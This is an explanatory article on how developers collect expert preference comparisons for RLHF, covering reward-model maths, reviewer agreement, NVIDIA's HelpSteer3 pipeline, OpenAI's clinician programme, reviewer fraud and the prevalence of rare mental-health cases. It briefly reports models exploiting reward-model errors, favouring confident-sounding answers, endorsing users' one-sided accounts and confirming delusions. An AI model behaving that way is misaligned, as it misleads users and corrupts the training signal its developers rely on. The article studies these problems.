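# Collecting Expert Preference Data for Rare and Hard AI Behaviours

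## What a preference comparison is and why experts are asked

A preference comparison is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. An AI model writes both responses, a person reads them and picks one, and the developer trains the model on many thousands of such picks. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Almost anyone can say which of two birthday poems reads better, but far fewer people can say which of two answers about a drug interaction is safer. For such specialised questions, developers turn to expert reviewers, whose training or work experience qualifies them to judge responses that a lay reader cannot judge reliably.

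### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. After this training, it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the untuned version named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the weekday on which 2009 began.

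Turning such a model into an assistant takes further training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that much later work built on, as applied to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote demonstrations, which are complete responses of the kind the model ought to give, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. People then ranked responses that the model had written. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score, and then used the scores to train the main model.

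Someone writing a demonstration has to produce a good answer from scratch, whereas someone making a comparison only has to recognise the better of two. Lambert regards this as one of the core reasons the method works, since telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, add that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct response that someone could write out. However, the chosen response is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

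Reviewers often also record how strong a preference is, such as on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", but developers commonly keep only the winner for training. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by having each labeller rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts in their reward-model data yielded many more than 33,000 comparisons.

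The reward model is usually a language model itself, with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. What connects those numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the probability that a reviewer prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. A response's score is therefore meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

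Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the reviewers' verdicts more probable. Each pair contributes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the recorded verdict. With the 73% above, the penalty is 0.31 if the reviewer chose A and 1.31 if the reviewer chose B. The resulting correction to the scores is proportional to 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The choice of reviewers therefore matters, because when the model already ranks a pair correctly with a score gap of 1, a mistaken verdict shifts the scores nearly three times as much as a correct one.

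In the last step, the main model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. No person takes part, and Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this step without any human labels. The reward model replaces the reviewers for every response, including responses unlike any they saw, and the main model can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues explain that developers limit this by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows as the main model drifts from its starting version. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the main model directly to the comparisons, a technique called direct preference optimisation.

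RLHF is now one of several stages in training a model. For mathematics or code, a program can often check whether the answer is right, and developers train the model on the result. Lambert assigns preference training to tasks where quality is hard to quantify, and much medical, legal and emotional advice fits that description.

### Comparing responses or scoring them

A reviewer can also score one response at a time against a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. Rubric scores serve as a training signal themselves, and they record why a response did well, which a choice between A and B does not. It is less clear whether rubrics capture an expert's judgement as faithfully as comparisons do.

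In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers both compare documents and score them against rubrics on the same 30 commercial legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents, and the team varied the prompt to produce three levels of quality. The comparisons recovered the intended order of quality with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.150 for the rubric scores. The lead was smaller when measured judgement by judgement, at 0.669 against 0.542. The quality differences were artificial, and the result comes from one set of rubrics in one profession. Still, the comparisons took less than half the time with no loss of accuracy, which is a strong argument for using them when reviewers are scarce and expensive.

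### Who does the judging

Three kinds of people make comparisons. A crowdworker does small paid tasks through a platform such as Prolific and needs no knowledge of the subject. A specialist has a degree or similar training in the prompt's field. A practising professional does the work in question for a living, as the lawyers above do.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends crowdworkers for judging simple preferences and fluency, and experts for judging technical accuracy and safety. It says that evaluating medical advice requires experts, but that crowdsourcing with strict quality control is often the only affordable way to build a reward model's training set. Much of the difficulty with expert data arises because reward models need a lot of data in the very areas where few people are qualified to provide it.

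In practice the categories overlap. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, employed 29 full-time annotators, all with bachelor's degrees, and routed prompts to them by expertise and past performance. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, the data company Surge AI recruited experts in mathematics and in each of 30 academic subjects, at $250 an hour. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from their partner firms at $1,000 an hour.

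The word "expert" in a dataset's description should be checked. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how researchers report on their annotators, places people with self-reported experience in the middle of its scale, below doctors, lawyers and trained linguists. A small result in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) supports that caution. Annotators had to decide whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared themselves experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't and 80.8% for student annotators recruited locally. According to the paper, Prolific's question about "English language" expertise probably didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

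### Measuring whether reviewers agree

When no answer key exists, the usual way to check reviewers is to measure their agreement rate, which is how often two reviewers give the same verdict on the same item. Ouyang and colleagues reported a rate of 72.6% for the labellers who produced their training data.

Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who tossed coins to choose between A and B would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce:

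kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the responses appear in random order and ties are excluded, chance agreement on a comparison is about 50%, so 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

Kappa is less intuitive when one verdict is very common. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show this in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* with two veterinary examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit to breed. One examiner passed 58 and the other 53. If they had passed dogs at random at those rates, both would have said "pass" 85.4% of the time (58/60 × 53/60) and both "fail" 0.4% of the time (2/60 × 7/60), so chance agreement is about 86%. Kowalska and colleagues then rebalanced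 the data by hand without changing the number of disagreements.

| | Actual verdicts | Rebalanced verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both examiners pass the eye | 52 | 27 |
| Both examiners fail the eye | 1 | 26 |
| Examiners disagree | 7 | 7 |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 86% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.18 | 0.77 |

Statisticians disagree about how to interpret this. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, report a more extreme case, in which three evaluators sorting clinical trials agreed 84% of the time but had a kappa of 0.04. They consider the low kappa a distortion and recommend another statistic, which was 0.88 on the same data. Kowalska and colleagues keep kappa and also report agreement on each verdict, which seems better for studying rare failures. Both examiners failed only one of the eight eyes that at least one of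 them failed. The 88% agreement rate concealed that they agreed about healthy eyes but hardly at all about diseased ones. Reviewers checking a model for an uncommon error face the same problem.

### Why lay reviewers stopped being enough

The InstructGPT labelling team of 2022 was about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they agreed with the researchers on which passages were sensitive and which responses were better, but it did not test subject knowledge. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, nearly nine in ten had a university degree and none had a doctorate.

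This was reasonable for the task. About 57% of the prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, such as a request for a short story about a bear at the beach. A separate group of labellers who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened group.

Models now write legal memos and answer graduate-level science questions, and a general reader cannot tell whether such a response is correct. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a survey of automatic scoring, also argues that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best human judgements can still improve them. Gehrmann cites evidence that reinforcement learning can produce errors which people find increasingly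 hard to detect, and that reward models tend to favour long and confident-sounding answers. This could become self-reinforcing, because a reviewer who cannot check an answer's substance judges its style, the reward model learns to favour that style, and the main model is trained to produce more of it.

Lay raters can miss things that trained raters notice, even in emotional support, where responses look easy to judge. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply as either a friend or a therapist to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. As a friend, the model more often endorsed the writer's account of events or verdict on other people, which could entrench a mistaken view of a quarrel. Lay raters, deciding by majority, caught 18 of the 30 instances that two raters from a professional counselling programme had both marked.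 They also rated the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, at 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. Thirty instances is a small number, and agreeing with someone who has been wronged can be appropriate. But a reward model trained on those helpfulness ratings would have learned almost nothing about the difference between the two kinds of reply.

Chi and colleagues found that the trained raters also had trouble agreeing on some qualities, with a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply was soothing but only 0.40 on endorsement. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), whose three expert annotators mostly agreed but sometimes reasonably differed, reached a similar view that an expert's verdict should be treated as evidence about quality rather than as the correct answer.

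Collecting expert comparisons can therefore be difficult for two separate reasons. The relevant cases may be rare, so a random sample of prompts from ordinary use will contain very few for experts to judge. The judgements may also be hard, so an expert may take a long time to reach a verdict and an equally qualified colleague may still disagree with it.

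## How expert comparisons are collected in production

A collection pipeline is the sequence of steps from choosing prompts to producing the comparisons that a developer trains on. The leading laboratories keep theirs largely private, and the best public account comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which publishes its preference data for free. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries or regions produced 40,476 comparisons, and it reprints the guidelines they followed. Three of the four subsets of the data required reviewers with a particular background.

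| Subset | Comparisons | Entry requirement | Vendor | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No special background | Scale AI | WildChat |
| STEM | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | WildChat |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | ShareGPT |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated | ShareGPT |

### Guidelines and taxonomies

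Collection begins with written guidelines on what reviewers should prefer. NVIDIA's annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. When they compared the two responses, they gave the most weight to helpfulness, followed by correctness and clarity, and could use length and complexity only to break ties.

The guidelines include a worked example that asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other names England but gets both details right. Annotators should prefer the first response, even though it contains more errors, because the user asked who won. Small rules like this can influence a model considerably. For example, annotators had to pick the shorter of two responses they found equally good, and a reward model could learn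 from many such choices to favour shorter responses.

General criteria are too vague for some sensitive subjects. A reviewer cannot tell from the word "helpful" whether a model should contradict a user who believes that an aircraft is stealing their thoughts. For such cases a developer needs a taxonomy, a document that sorts situations into types and describes good and bad responses to each. Contractors may know it by another name. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker recalls grading chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 against a "bible" on how the assistant should respond, and justifying each grade in writing.

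### Recruitment and contracts

A developer can hire reviewers itself or go through a vendor, which recruits, pays and supervises them. Besides NVIDIA's two vendors, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that place programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists with companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists, directly or through vendors, even though they had the strongest models, and took this as a sign that models could not yet replace specialists.

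Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, describes a market in which vendors cannot organise enough people and so favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Customers must book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and often cannot postpone it if their model isn't ready because the vendor has already scheduled its people. Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly delivered promised data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

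People who meet the entry requirement usually also have to pass a test. For the first HelpSteer dataset, in 2023, NVIDIA gave candidates a training course and trial assignments, and only those who passed could join. Trial assignments test a candidate's ability to judge responses, which can't be inferred from a degree alone.

### Choosing prompts

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from two public collections of ChatGPT conversations. WildChat has a million conversations, and ShareGPT has about 90,000 that users volunteered. The team grouped the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity and the ShareGPT prompts by language, then sampled from each group.

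Sampling by group can protect rare categories only if the developer takes more from small groups than their share of the data. NVIDIA kept roughly to the shares in ShareGPT, so Python makes up 38.2% of the Code subset and Bash makes up 1.0%. Bash, a language for controlling a computer from the command line, therefore has about 89 comparisons. A situation a hundred times rarer would probably yield one comparison or none.

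A developer with its own chatbot can use its customers' conversations instead. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies, partly to make the model less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information beforehand, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Real conversations are the most faithful source of rare cases, but some, such as those with people in a mental health crisis, are very private.

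### Generating the response pairs

For each prompt, Wang and colleagues had two models each write a response. They used 17 models that were popular in August 2024, ranging from Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters to NVIDIA's own Nemotron with 340 billion.

A laboratory training its own model would normally collect comparisons on responses from the current version of that model or a close relative. Lambert advises this because each model has its own patterns of writing, and the reward model has to score those. Expert comparisons therefore become less useful as the model changes. A cardiologist's verdicts on last year's model may concern mistakes that the new model no longer makes, and cannot cover its new mistakes.

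Many prompts come in the middle of a conversation. NVIDIA did not want text from ChatGPT in its data, so the team replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from the open models and showed annotators the edited conversation. The result was sometimes unnatural, because the user's next message answered a reply that was no longer there. The team read about a hundred edited conversations before annotation began and judged the problem rare enough to accept. Annotators compared only the final replies, and the conversation before them was limited to 2,000 words.

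Reviewers can also talk to the model live. At each turn they choose between two replies, and the conversation continues from the one they choose. This produces natural conversations, but the same person writes the prompts and judges the replies. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether different people should do the two tasks, since a prompt's author may favour the reply that agrees with them.

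### What the reviewer records

The reviewer sees the conversation, the two responses and a scale. NVIDIA's scale runs from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). It has no zero, so reviewers cannot declare a tie. They must choose the better response unless neither is valid, which they mark with a separate option.

The guidelines link the strength of a preference to the earlier ratings, and "much better" requires a gap of at least two points in helpfulness. Use of the scale may still depend on who runs the project. Scale AI's annotators mostly chose "better", at −2 or 2, whereas Translated's annotators mostly gave preferences near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. A developer that trains on preference strength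 should check whether vendors use the scale differently before attributing differences in strength to the responses.

Each annotator also justified the choice in one or two sentences. These justifications make careless work easier to spot and give some idea of what people were judging. Words about correctness appeared in 62.4% of the justifications in the STEM subset and 49.4% of those in the General subset. The two subsets had different prompts as well as different annotators, so this does not prove that the specialists checked facts more carefully.

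Annotators could look things up online, but not in paywalled sources or with AI tools. The paywall rule would handicap some experts, such as a doctor who might normally check a dose in a subscription reference work or a lawyer who might look for a precedent in a commercial database.

### Quality checks and merging verdicts

Vendors check work both automatically and by hand, and remove annotators who perform poorly. After that, the developer has to turn several people's verdicts on the same pair into one. NVIDIA collected three to five verdicts per pair and processed them as follows:

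1. If even one annotator answered that neither response was valid, the team discarded the pair.
2. Otherwise it kept the three verdicts that agreed most closely and dropped any others.
3. If those three still differed by more than 2 points, it discarded the pair.
4. It averaged the three verdicts and rounded to the nearest whole number.

The verdicts in this table are invented for illustration.

| Verdicts | Verdicts kept | Result |
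|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 2: Response 2 is better |
| −2, −2, −1, 2, 3 | −2, −2, −1 | −2: Response 1 is better |
| −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 0: a tie, published but not used to train reward models |
| −3, 1, 2 | −3, 1, 2 | Discarded, because the verdicts differ by 5 points |
| 2, 2, neither valid | None | Discarded |

The second row is the troubling one because its result doesn't show that two of the five annotators preferred Response 2, one of them strongly. Those two may have been careless, or they may have noticed a mistake that the other three missed.

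### Batches and retraining

Vendors usually deliver comparisons in batches. Lambert's example of a small contract lasts six weeks, is worth about $500,000, and has weekly deliveries. In the first weeks, the developer and vendor calibrate by comparing the results with what the developer wanted and correcting the instructions. They expect to discard more of the early data than of the later data. The developer hopes the data will be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

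Meanwhile, the developer keeps retraining the model on the comparisons collected so far and uses the improved model to write the responses for the next batch. Meta went through 14 such stages for Llama 2 in 2023. If training goes badly, the contract still requires the developer to keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that are never used in a final model.

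Wang and colleagues used NVIDIA's data to train reward models that picked the better response 82.4% of the time on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two public tests, about ten percentage points above the best earlier results. They went through the data only once, because Bradley-Terry reward models tend to overfit when trained on the same comparisons more than once.

### Where rare and hard cases drop out

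These were good results for a general-purpose dataset, but the same pipeline has large gaps, most of them deliberate, as a source of expert judgement on rare or hard cases.

Before annotators saw any prompts or responses, the team used software and manual checks to remove potentially unsafe ones. The checks covered harmful or illegal content, profanity, stereotypes and personal information. Annotators then had to flag any remaining prompt that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and nobody rated flagged prompts. One example in the guidelines is "What should I do if I'm feeling depressed or suicidal?" The rule applied regardless of the user's intent, so annotators also had to skip a request for an imaginary dialogue between a psychologist and a patient with self-harm tendencies.

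This precaution was sensible because the annotators had not qualified as clinicians or lawyers, and the team wanted to protect them from disturbing material. But these comparisons include almost no examples of how to respond to a suicidal user, so a reward model trained on them will score such responses by extrapolating from recipes, essays and physics problems.

The rule about invalid responses also removes hard cases, though less obviously. When a question is too hard for both models, an annotator may well mark both responses invalid, which removes the pair. Some of these pairs would have added little, since both answers were useless, but they also come from the questions on which the models most needed to improve.

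Wang and colleagues also remove pairs when even the three closest verdicts are far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or the annotators missed something important. Both can be true of a hard case, but the verdicts may also differ because qualified people hold different views. The account of the filters does not include how many pairs each one removed, so the number of hard cases lost is unknown.

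The filtering also affects the reported agreement. The team measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa was 0.89 overall and lowest in the Multilingual subset, at 0.86. That agreement is very high, but it was calculated after the team had removed outliers and the most contested pairs, and Wang and colleagues name this filtering as one reason for it.

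Filtering out the verdicts that disagree most can make even random judgements look unanimous. Suppose five people judge every pair by tossing a coin for A or B, and the developer keeps the three verdicts that agree best. At least three of the five tosses must match, so the three kept verdicts are always identical, giving an agreement rate of 100% and a kappa of 1. NVIDIA's scale had six steps and many pairs may have had only three annotators, so the real effect was much smaller. Still, anyone measuring how well reviewers agree on hard cases should calculate kappa before filtering.

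The dataset has code prompts and prompts in 13 languages, but all its code prompts are in English. Its 2,000-word limit also excludes long conversations in which a user's distress might become clear only gradually.

### OpenAI's clinician programme

OpenAI sought out the kinds of conversations that NVIDIA removed and recruited clinicians to judge how its models handled them. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Such cases are very rare. For example, about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

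OpenAI describes a five-step process. Staff first map the types of harm that could occur. They then begin to measure them with tests, real conversations and user research. Outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies. Next, OpenAI trains the model further and changes the product. It then measures again and repeats whatever needs more work. As part of this process, OpenAI writes and refines taxonomies of sensitive conversations, which it uses to teach the model and track its behaviour.

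The experts come from what OpenAI calls its Global Physician Network, a group of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, worked on the mental health project over a few months. Each did at least one of four kinds of task:

- writing ideal responses to prompts about mental health
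- analysing the model's responses from a clinical point of view
- rating the safety of responses from different models
- giving general guidance and feedback on OpenAI's approach

Only the safety ratings resemble preference comparisons. If two models answered the same prompt and a clinician rated one answer safer, OpenAI could turn the ratings into a comparison. The ideal responses are demonstrations, like those Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT. The analyses and guidance would mainly help improve the taxonomies. OpenAI does not publish how much of this work became training comparisons. It does report an evaluation in which psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to compare the new GPT-5 with earlier models. The clinicians may have made very few of the comparisons used in training and had most of their influence through the taxonomies.

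NVIDIA removed the pairs that divided its annotators. OpenAI, at least in what it published, instead measured how often clinicians reached the same conclusion and reported a range of 71% to 77%.

OpenAI was still using the network in 2026. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions the network in connection with a feature that lets adults choose whom ChatGPT should notify when they may need support. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described another use. The company had trained a model to write short notes about earlier signs of danger for ChatGPT to consider in later conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in forensic psychology and suicide prevention, advised on when the model should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation was relevant and how long ChatGPT should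 consider it.

Expert advice on when to write a note applies to every conversation that meets the condition, whereas a comparison teaches the model about one pair of responses. Advice therefore seems an efficient use of a few hundred clinicians' time, although a mistake in it also affects all of those conversations.

### Checking credentials

Anyone paying for expert comparisons has to check that the annotators are experts. Wang and colleagues list the degrees and work experience they required but do not explain how the vendors verified them. Vendors can look up doctors' and lawyers' licences in a public register. This shows that someone with that name is qualified, but not that the annotator is that person.

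Impersonation is a practical problem because people sell access to vendors' accounts. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them, but sellers kept advertising on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram.

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters accompanied a seller as he opened an account on Outlier, a Scale AI platform. Outlier looks for VPNs, which hide a user's location, so the seller used a service that made his connection appear to come from a Spanish home. Outlier sent a code to a Spanish phone number and then asked for photo identification. The reporters stopped there, so they didn't find out whether the identity check would have worked. However, the scheme relies on European phone numbers and identity documents, and a seller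 can meet a request for a genuine document by borrowing one from a willing owner.

Identity checks also don't show whether someone is good at the work, but trial assignments do, unless the candidate uses an AI model to complete them.

### Reviewers who secretly use AI

Undeclared AI use defeats the purpose of expert data, because developers pay specialists for judgement that their models lack. If a specialist asks a chatbot which response is better and copies the answer, the developer gets a model's opinion instead of an expert's. The temptation to do this is presumably greatest on hard items, which take the longest to judge properly.

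Some contractors use AI to do work they were hired to do themselves. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and showed Cox an apparent termination letter that mentioned the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that contractors must install time-tracking software and that some had used AI to rate AI output.

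On OpenAI's projects, a second layer of contractors checks the work of the first. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and tasks finished suspiciously fast. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, these checkers may not use AI detection software, which the document calls unreliable, and may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. They should judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of relying on one clue. They also mustn't tell a contractor what raised suspicion, since that would teach the contractor what to hide.

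Most of these signs are in the written justifications, so a reviewer who copies only an AI model's verdict and writes the justification personally leaves far fewer of them. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses only the verdicts. The developer has an AI model judge the same pairs and groups them by its verdict. Within each group, the test measures whether a reviewer's verdict matches a colleague's more often when both judged the same pair than when they judged different pairs.

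As an example with invented numbers, take the pairs for which the AI model prefers A, and suppose that an honest colleague prefers A in 70% of them. Someone who copies the AI model always answers A, so they match the colleague 70% of the time whether we compare their verdicts on the same pair or on different pairs in the group, a difference of zero. An honest reviewer who also prefers A in 70% of cases would match the colleague on different pairs 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). On the same pair they might match 78% of the time, because both noticed things that the AI model missed, and this difference of 20 percentage points is evidence of human judgement.

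Zhang and colleagues tried this test on 10,461 comparisons by people they treated as honest, after replacing some of these people with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The test scored an honest reviewer above a cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Four alternative methods did so between 65% and 70% of the time, and each did worse than guessing in a tenth of the trials.

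The test has limits that matter for expert work. Some honest reviewers scored lower than the average cheat, so a low score is a reason to look more closely, not to dismiss someone. The test works best when the developer uses the same AI model as the cheat. It is designed to catch people who copy or guess outright, and may miss someone who forms an opinion and then adjusts it after consulting a chatbot. Above all, it depends on reviewers sharing knowledge that the AI model lacks. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4 and four weaker models, all of which today's models have long surpassed. As models come closer to expert judgement, honest experts will be harder to tell from copiers.

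Some bad data come from human sabotage rather than AI. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox of choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. NVIDIA's method of keeping the three closest verdicts would usually exclude one saboteur's verdicts, but it would also discard the verdict of a lone expert who had found a real error. Nobody can distinguish the two from the numbers alone, though reading the written justifications before discarding any verdicts might help.

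### How little laboratories disclose

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how developers balance human and AI comparisons when training the latest models. One reason for this opacity is that vendors' standard terms often forbid customers to publish the data they buy.

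Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's everyday pipeline comes from Cox's reporting, which draws on internal documents and anonymous contractors. For its clinician programme, OpenAI has published the number of experts and the kinds of work they did, but not the number of comparisons or the rules for discarding them. NVIDIA's public guidelines show that annotators skipped questions about suicide, but only the owner of a commercial pipeline can check whether it has a similar rule.

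## Rare behaviours and how cases of them are found

A rare behaviour is how a model acts in a kind of situation that makes up a very small share of its use. Developers express that share as a prevalence, such as one message in 10,000. Whether a prevalence counts as rare depends on how much the experts can read, because the expected number of cases in a random sample is the sample size times the prevalence. For collecting comparisons, a situation is rare when that number is too small to be useful. If NVIDIA had drawn its 40,476 comparisons at random from traffic in which one message in 10,000 came from a user with signs of psychosis, about four would have concerned such a user.

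### How often the situation arises and how often the model fails

Prevalence says nothing about how well the model copes. That depends on the failure rate, the share of those situations in which the model responds badly. Multiplying prevalence by failure rate gives the share of all messages that get a bad response. Very different problems can produce the same result, as in this invented example:

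| Situation | Prevalence | Failure rate | Share of all messages with a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| User shows signs of psychosis | 0.01% | 5% | 1 in 200,000 |
| User asks for a calculation | 10% | 0.005% | 1 in 200,000 |

An expert who has found 100 messages from users with signs of psychosis can expect about five of the responses to be bad. Requests for calculations are common, but someone would have to check about 20,000 responses to find one failure. Scarce prompts are usually the greater obstacle to collecting comparisons, because a developer can have its models write any number of responses to one prompt but can't generate more real messages from people in crisis.

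OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports how common undesired responses are in live use separately from failure rates on deliberately difficult conversations. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the previous model on the difficult conversations, but live measurements suggested a slight improvement, with low statistical confidence.

Multiplying prevalence by a failure rate from difficult tests would therefore be a mistake. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of GPT-5 failed 73% of the mental health tests. OpenAI built those tests around cases that its models had handled badly, so the failure rate with ordinary users was presumably much lower.

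### Rare cases and hard cases

Rarity is a property of the situation, and hardness is a property of the judgement. Either can occur without the other.

| | Easy for a qualified person to judge | Hard even for experts to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Common situation** | Which of two birthday poems reads better | Which of two research proposals is more promising |
| **Rare situation** | Which of two replies in a little-used language is more fluent | Which of two replies is safer for a user who may be developing psychosis |

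A native speaker can compare two replies in a little-used language within a minute, but the prompts and the speaker are hard to find. Research proposals are plentiful but hard to judge. Conversations with possibly psychotic users are hard to find, and judging them is slow and contested.

### How common the known cases are

OpenAI published the following estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. The last column is the number of randomly chosen messages that would contain 1,000 cases on average.

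| Possible signs of | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | Messages needed for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 10 million |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% | 2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 3.3 million |

In the suicide figures, the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, whereas the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The user figures are higher because a person who sends many messages counts if even a few of them show signs. Since one person can send many messages, 1,000 messages may come from far fewer than 1,000 people.

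The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts 0.07% of 800 million weekly users at about 560,000 people a week, and 0.15% at 1.2 million. There are many cases, but they are hard to find.

How rare a behaviour is also depends on the subject of the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Of these, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the AI confirmed a delusion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. A developer looking for such cases should therefore sample by topic first.

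OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. A study of Ash, a mental health chatbot, suggests how much the definition of a case can matter. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, several of whom work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, had an AI judge check each session four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. In 10,000 sessions from September 2025, they counted any session flagged by at least one check and got 576. In 10,000 from December, they required three of the four checks to agree and got 224. Users may have changed in the meantime, but the stricter rule probably explains much of the drop.

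### What a random sample yields

At a prevalence of 0.01%, experts would have to read about ten million messages to find a thousand cases. At 30 seconds a message, that would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

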